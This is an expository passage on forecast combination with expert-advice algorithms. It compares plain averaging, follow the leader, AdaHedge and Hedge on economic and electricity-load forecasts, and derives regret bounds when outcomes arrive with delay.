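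The experts are very unequal in forecasts of US economic growth. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) combines 1,000 neural networks whose internal connections are random and fixed, so only the output layer learns from data. The table below gives the squared errors for 48 quarterly forecasts, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average growth rate of earlier years. Both rows use the same network design. In the first row, the networks differ only in their random connections. In the second, they also differ in two settings, one of which makes about a fifth of them predict almost no variation.

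| Set of experts | Plain average | Follow the leader | AdaHedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar networks | 0.730 | 0.587 | 0.590 |
| More varied networks | 0.832 | 0.465 | 0.484 |

Adding variety made the plain average worse and the learned weights better. The plain average has to include the useless networks, while the two algorithms soon drop them. AdaHedge did better than the plain average in all 16 combinations of network design and type of variety, while follow the leader did worse than the plain average in two of them. With only 48 rounds, a few unusual quarters can have a large effect on these comparisons.

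The French results fit this pattern. The three weather providers were close in quality at 24 hours, so an algorithm had little to learn. EDF's 24 models varied more, and several of the best were good only at certain times. During the lockdown, the improvement came from expanding the set of experts. ML-Poly had an error of 2,453 MW with the base models alone and 1,086 MW when it could also use the corrections.

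### When outcomes arrive late

EDF requires forecasts every day at noon for the next 48 half-hours, so Devaine and colleagues let their algorithms update the weights from past costs only once a day. Fixed share was clearly better than the best fixed blend between noon and 9 p.m., but slightly worse between 6 a.m. and noon, when its information was oldest. The researchers expect that an extra update around midnight would help.

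The cost of updating once a day follows from Hedge's bound. If each day counts as one round, its cost is the sum of 48 half-hourly costs and can be as high as 48. With half-hourly costs between 0 and 1, the bound is

48 × √((T/48) × ln K / 2) = √(48 T ln K / 2),

which is √48, or 6.9, times the bound without delay. For 24 experts and 15,360 half-hours, it rises from 156 to 1,082.

The same factor appears when every outcome is late by a fixed number of rounds, τ. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, trace the standard solution to Weinberger and Ordentlich in 2002: run τ + 1 copies of an algorithm and let them take turns. By the time a copy's turn comes round again, the outcome of its last prediction is known, so no copy experiences any delay. Each copy plays T/(τ + 1) rounds. If the algorithm's regret without delay is at most f(T), the total is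 at most

(τ + 1) × f(T/(τ + 1)).

The overall regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets, because the total loss of the best single expert is at least the combined loss of the best experts chosen separately for each copy. When f grows like √T, the delay multiplies the bound by √(τ + 1).

With full feedback, no method can avoid this factor in the worst case. An adversary can keep the costs the same within each block of τ + 1 rounds, so the algorithm learns nothing about them until the block is over. The game then amounts to T/(τ + 1) rounds with costs τ + 1 times as large.

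Joulani and colleagues extend the method to delays that vary. The algorithm uses any copy that is not waiting for an outcome and creates a new one if all are waiting. The number of copies is then one more than the largest number of outcomes outstanding at once.

Delay does far less harm when the costs are independent random draws, because it then adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. Suppose one of two experts is better by 0.1 per round and the algorithm follows the leader. If every cost arrives 47 rounds late, the initial period of uncertainty lasts 47 rounds longer, which adds at most 4.7 to the pseudo-regret, however long the game lasts.

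For mixable costs such as squared error, regret need not grow with T. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2018) show in *Aggregating Strategies for Long-term Forecasting* that independent copies preserve this property. With logarithmic cost, 24 experts and a delay of 47 rounds, the regret is at most 48 × ln 24, or about 153. They also give a version without copies that they consider more practical, although its bound grows like √T.

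Copies are wasteful because each one learns from only a small part of the data. For example, forecasting economic growth a year ahead every quarter requires four copies, since three more forecasts are due before the first outcome is known. Over 48 quarters, each copy would learn from at most 12 outcomes. Ballarin and colleagues describe which costs are available at such horizons, but their regret bounds and results are for forecasts one quarter ahead.

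A single algorithm can instead update whenever an outcome arrives. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits its regret into the regret without delay and a penalty for how far its predictions drift while outcomes are outstanding. For Hedge, the penalty is easy to bound. Each missing cost changes the expected cost of the next pick by at most η/4, because the covariance of two numbers between 0 and 1 is never more than 1/4. With τ costs missing in each round, the bound becomes

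(ln K)/η + ηT/8 + τηT/4.

At the best learning rate, this bound is √(1 + 2τ) times the bound without delay. For the French example, with a constant delay of 47 half-hours, the bound is 1,523 for the single algorithm and 1,082 for the 48 copies. The single algorithm has the weaker guarantee, but it learns from every outcome.
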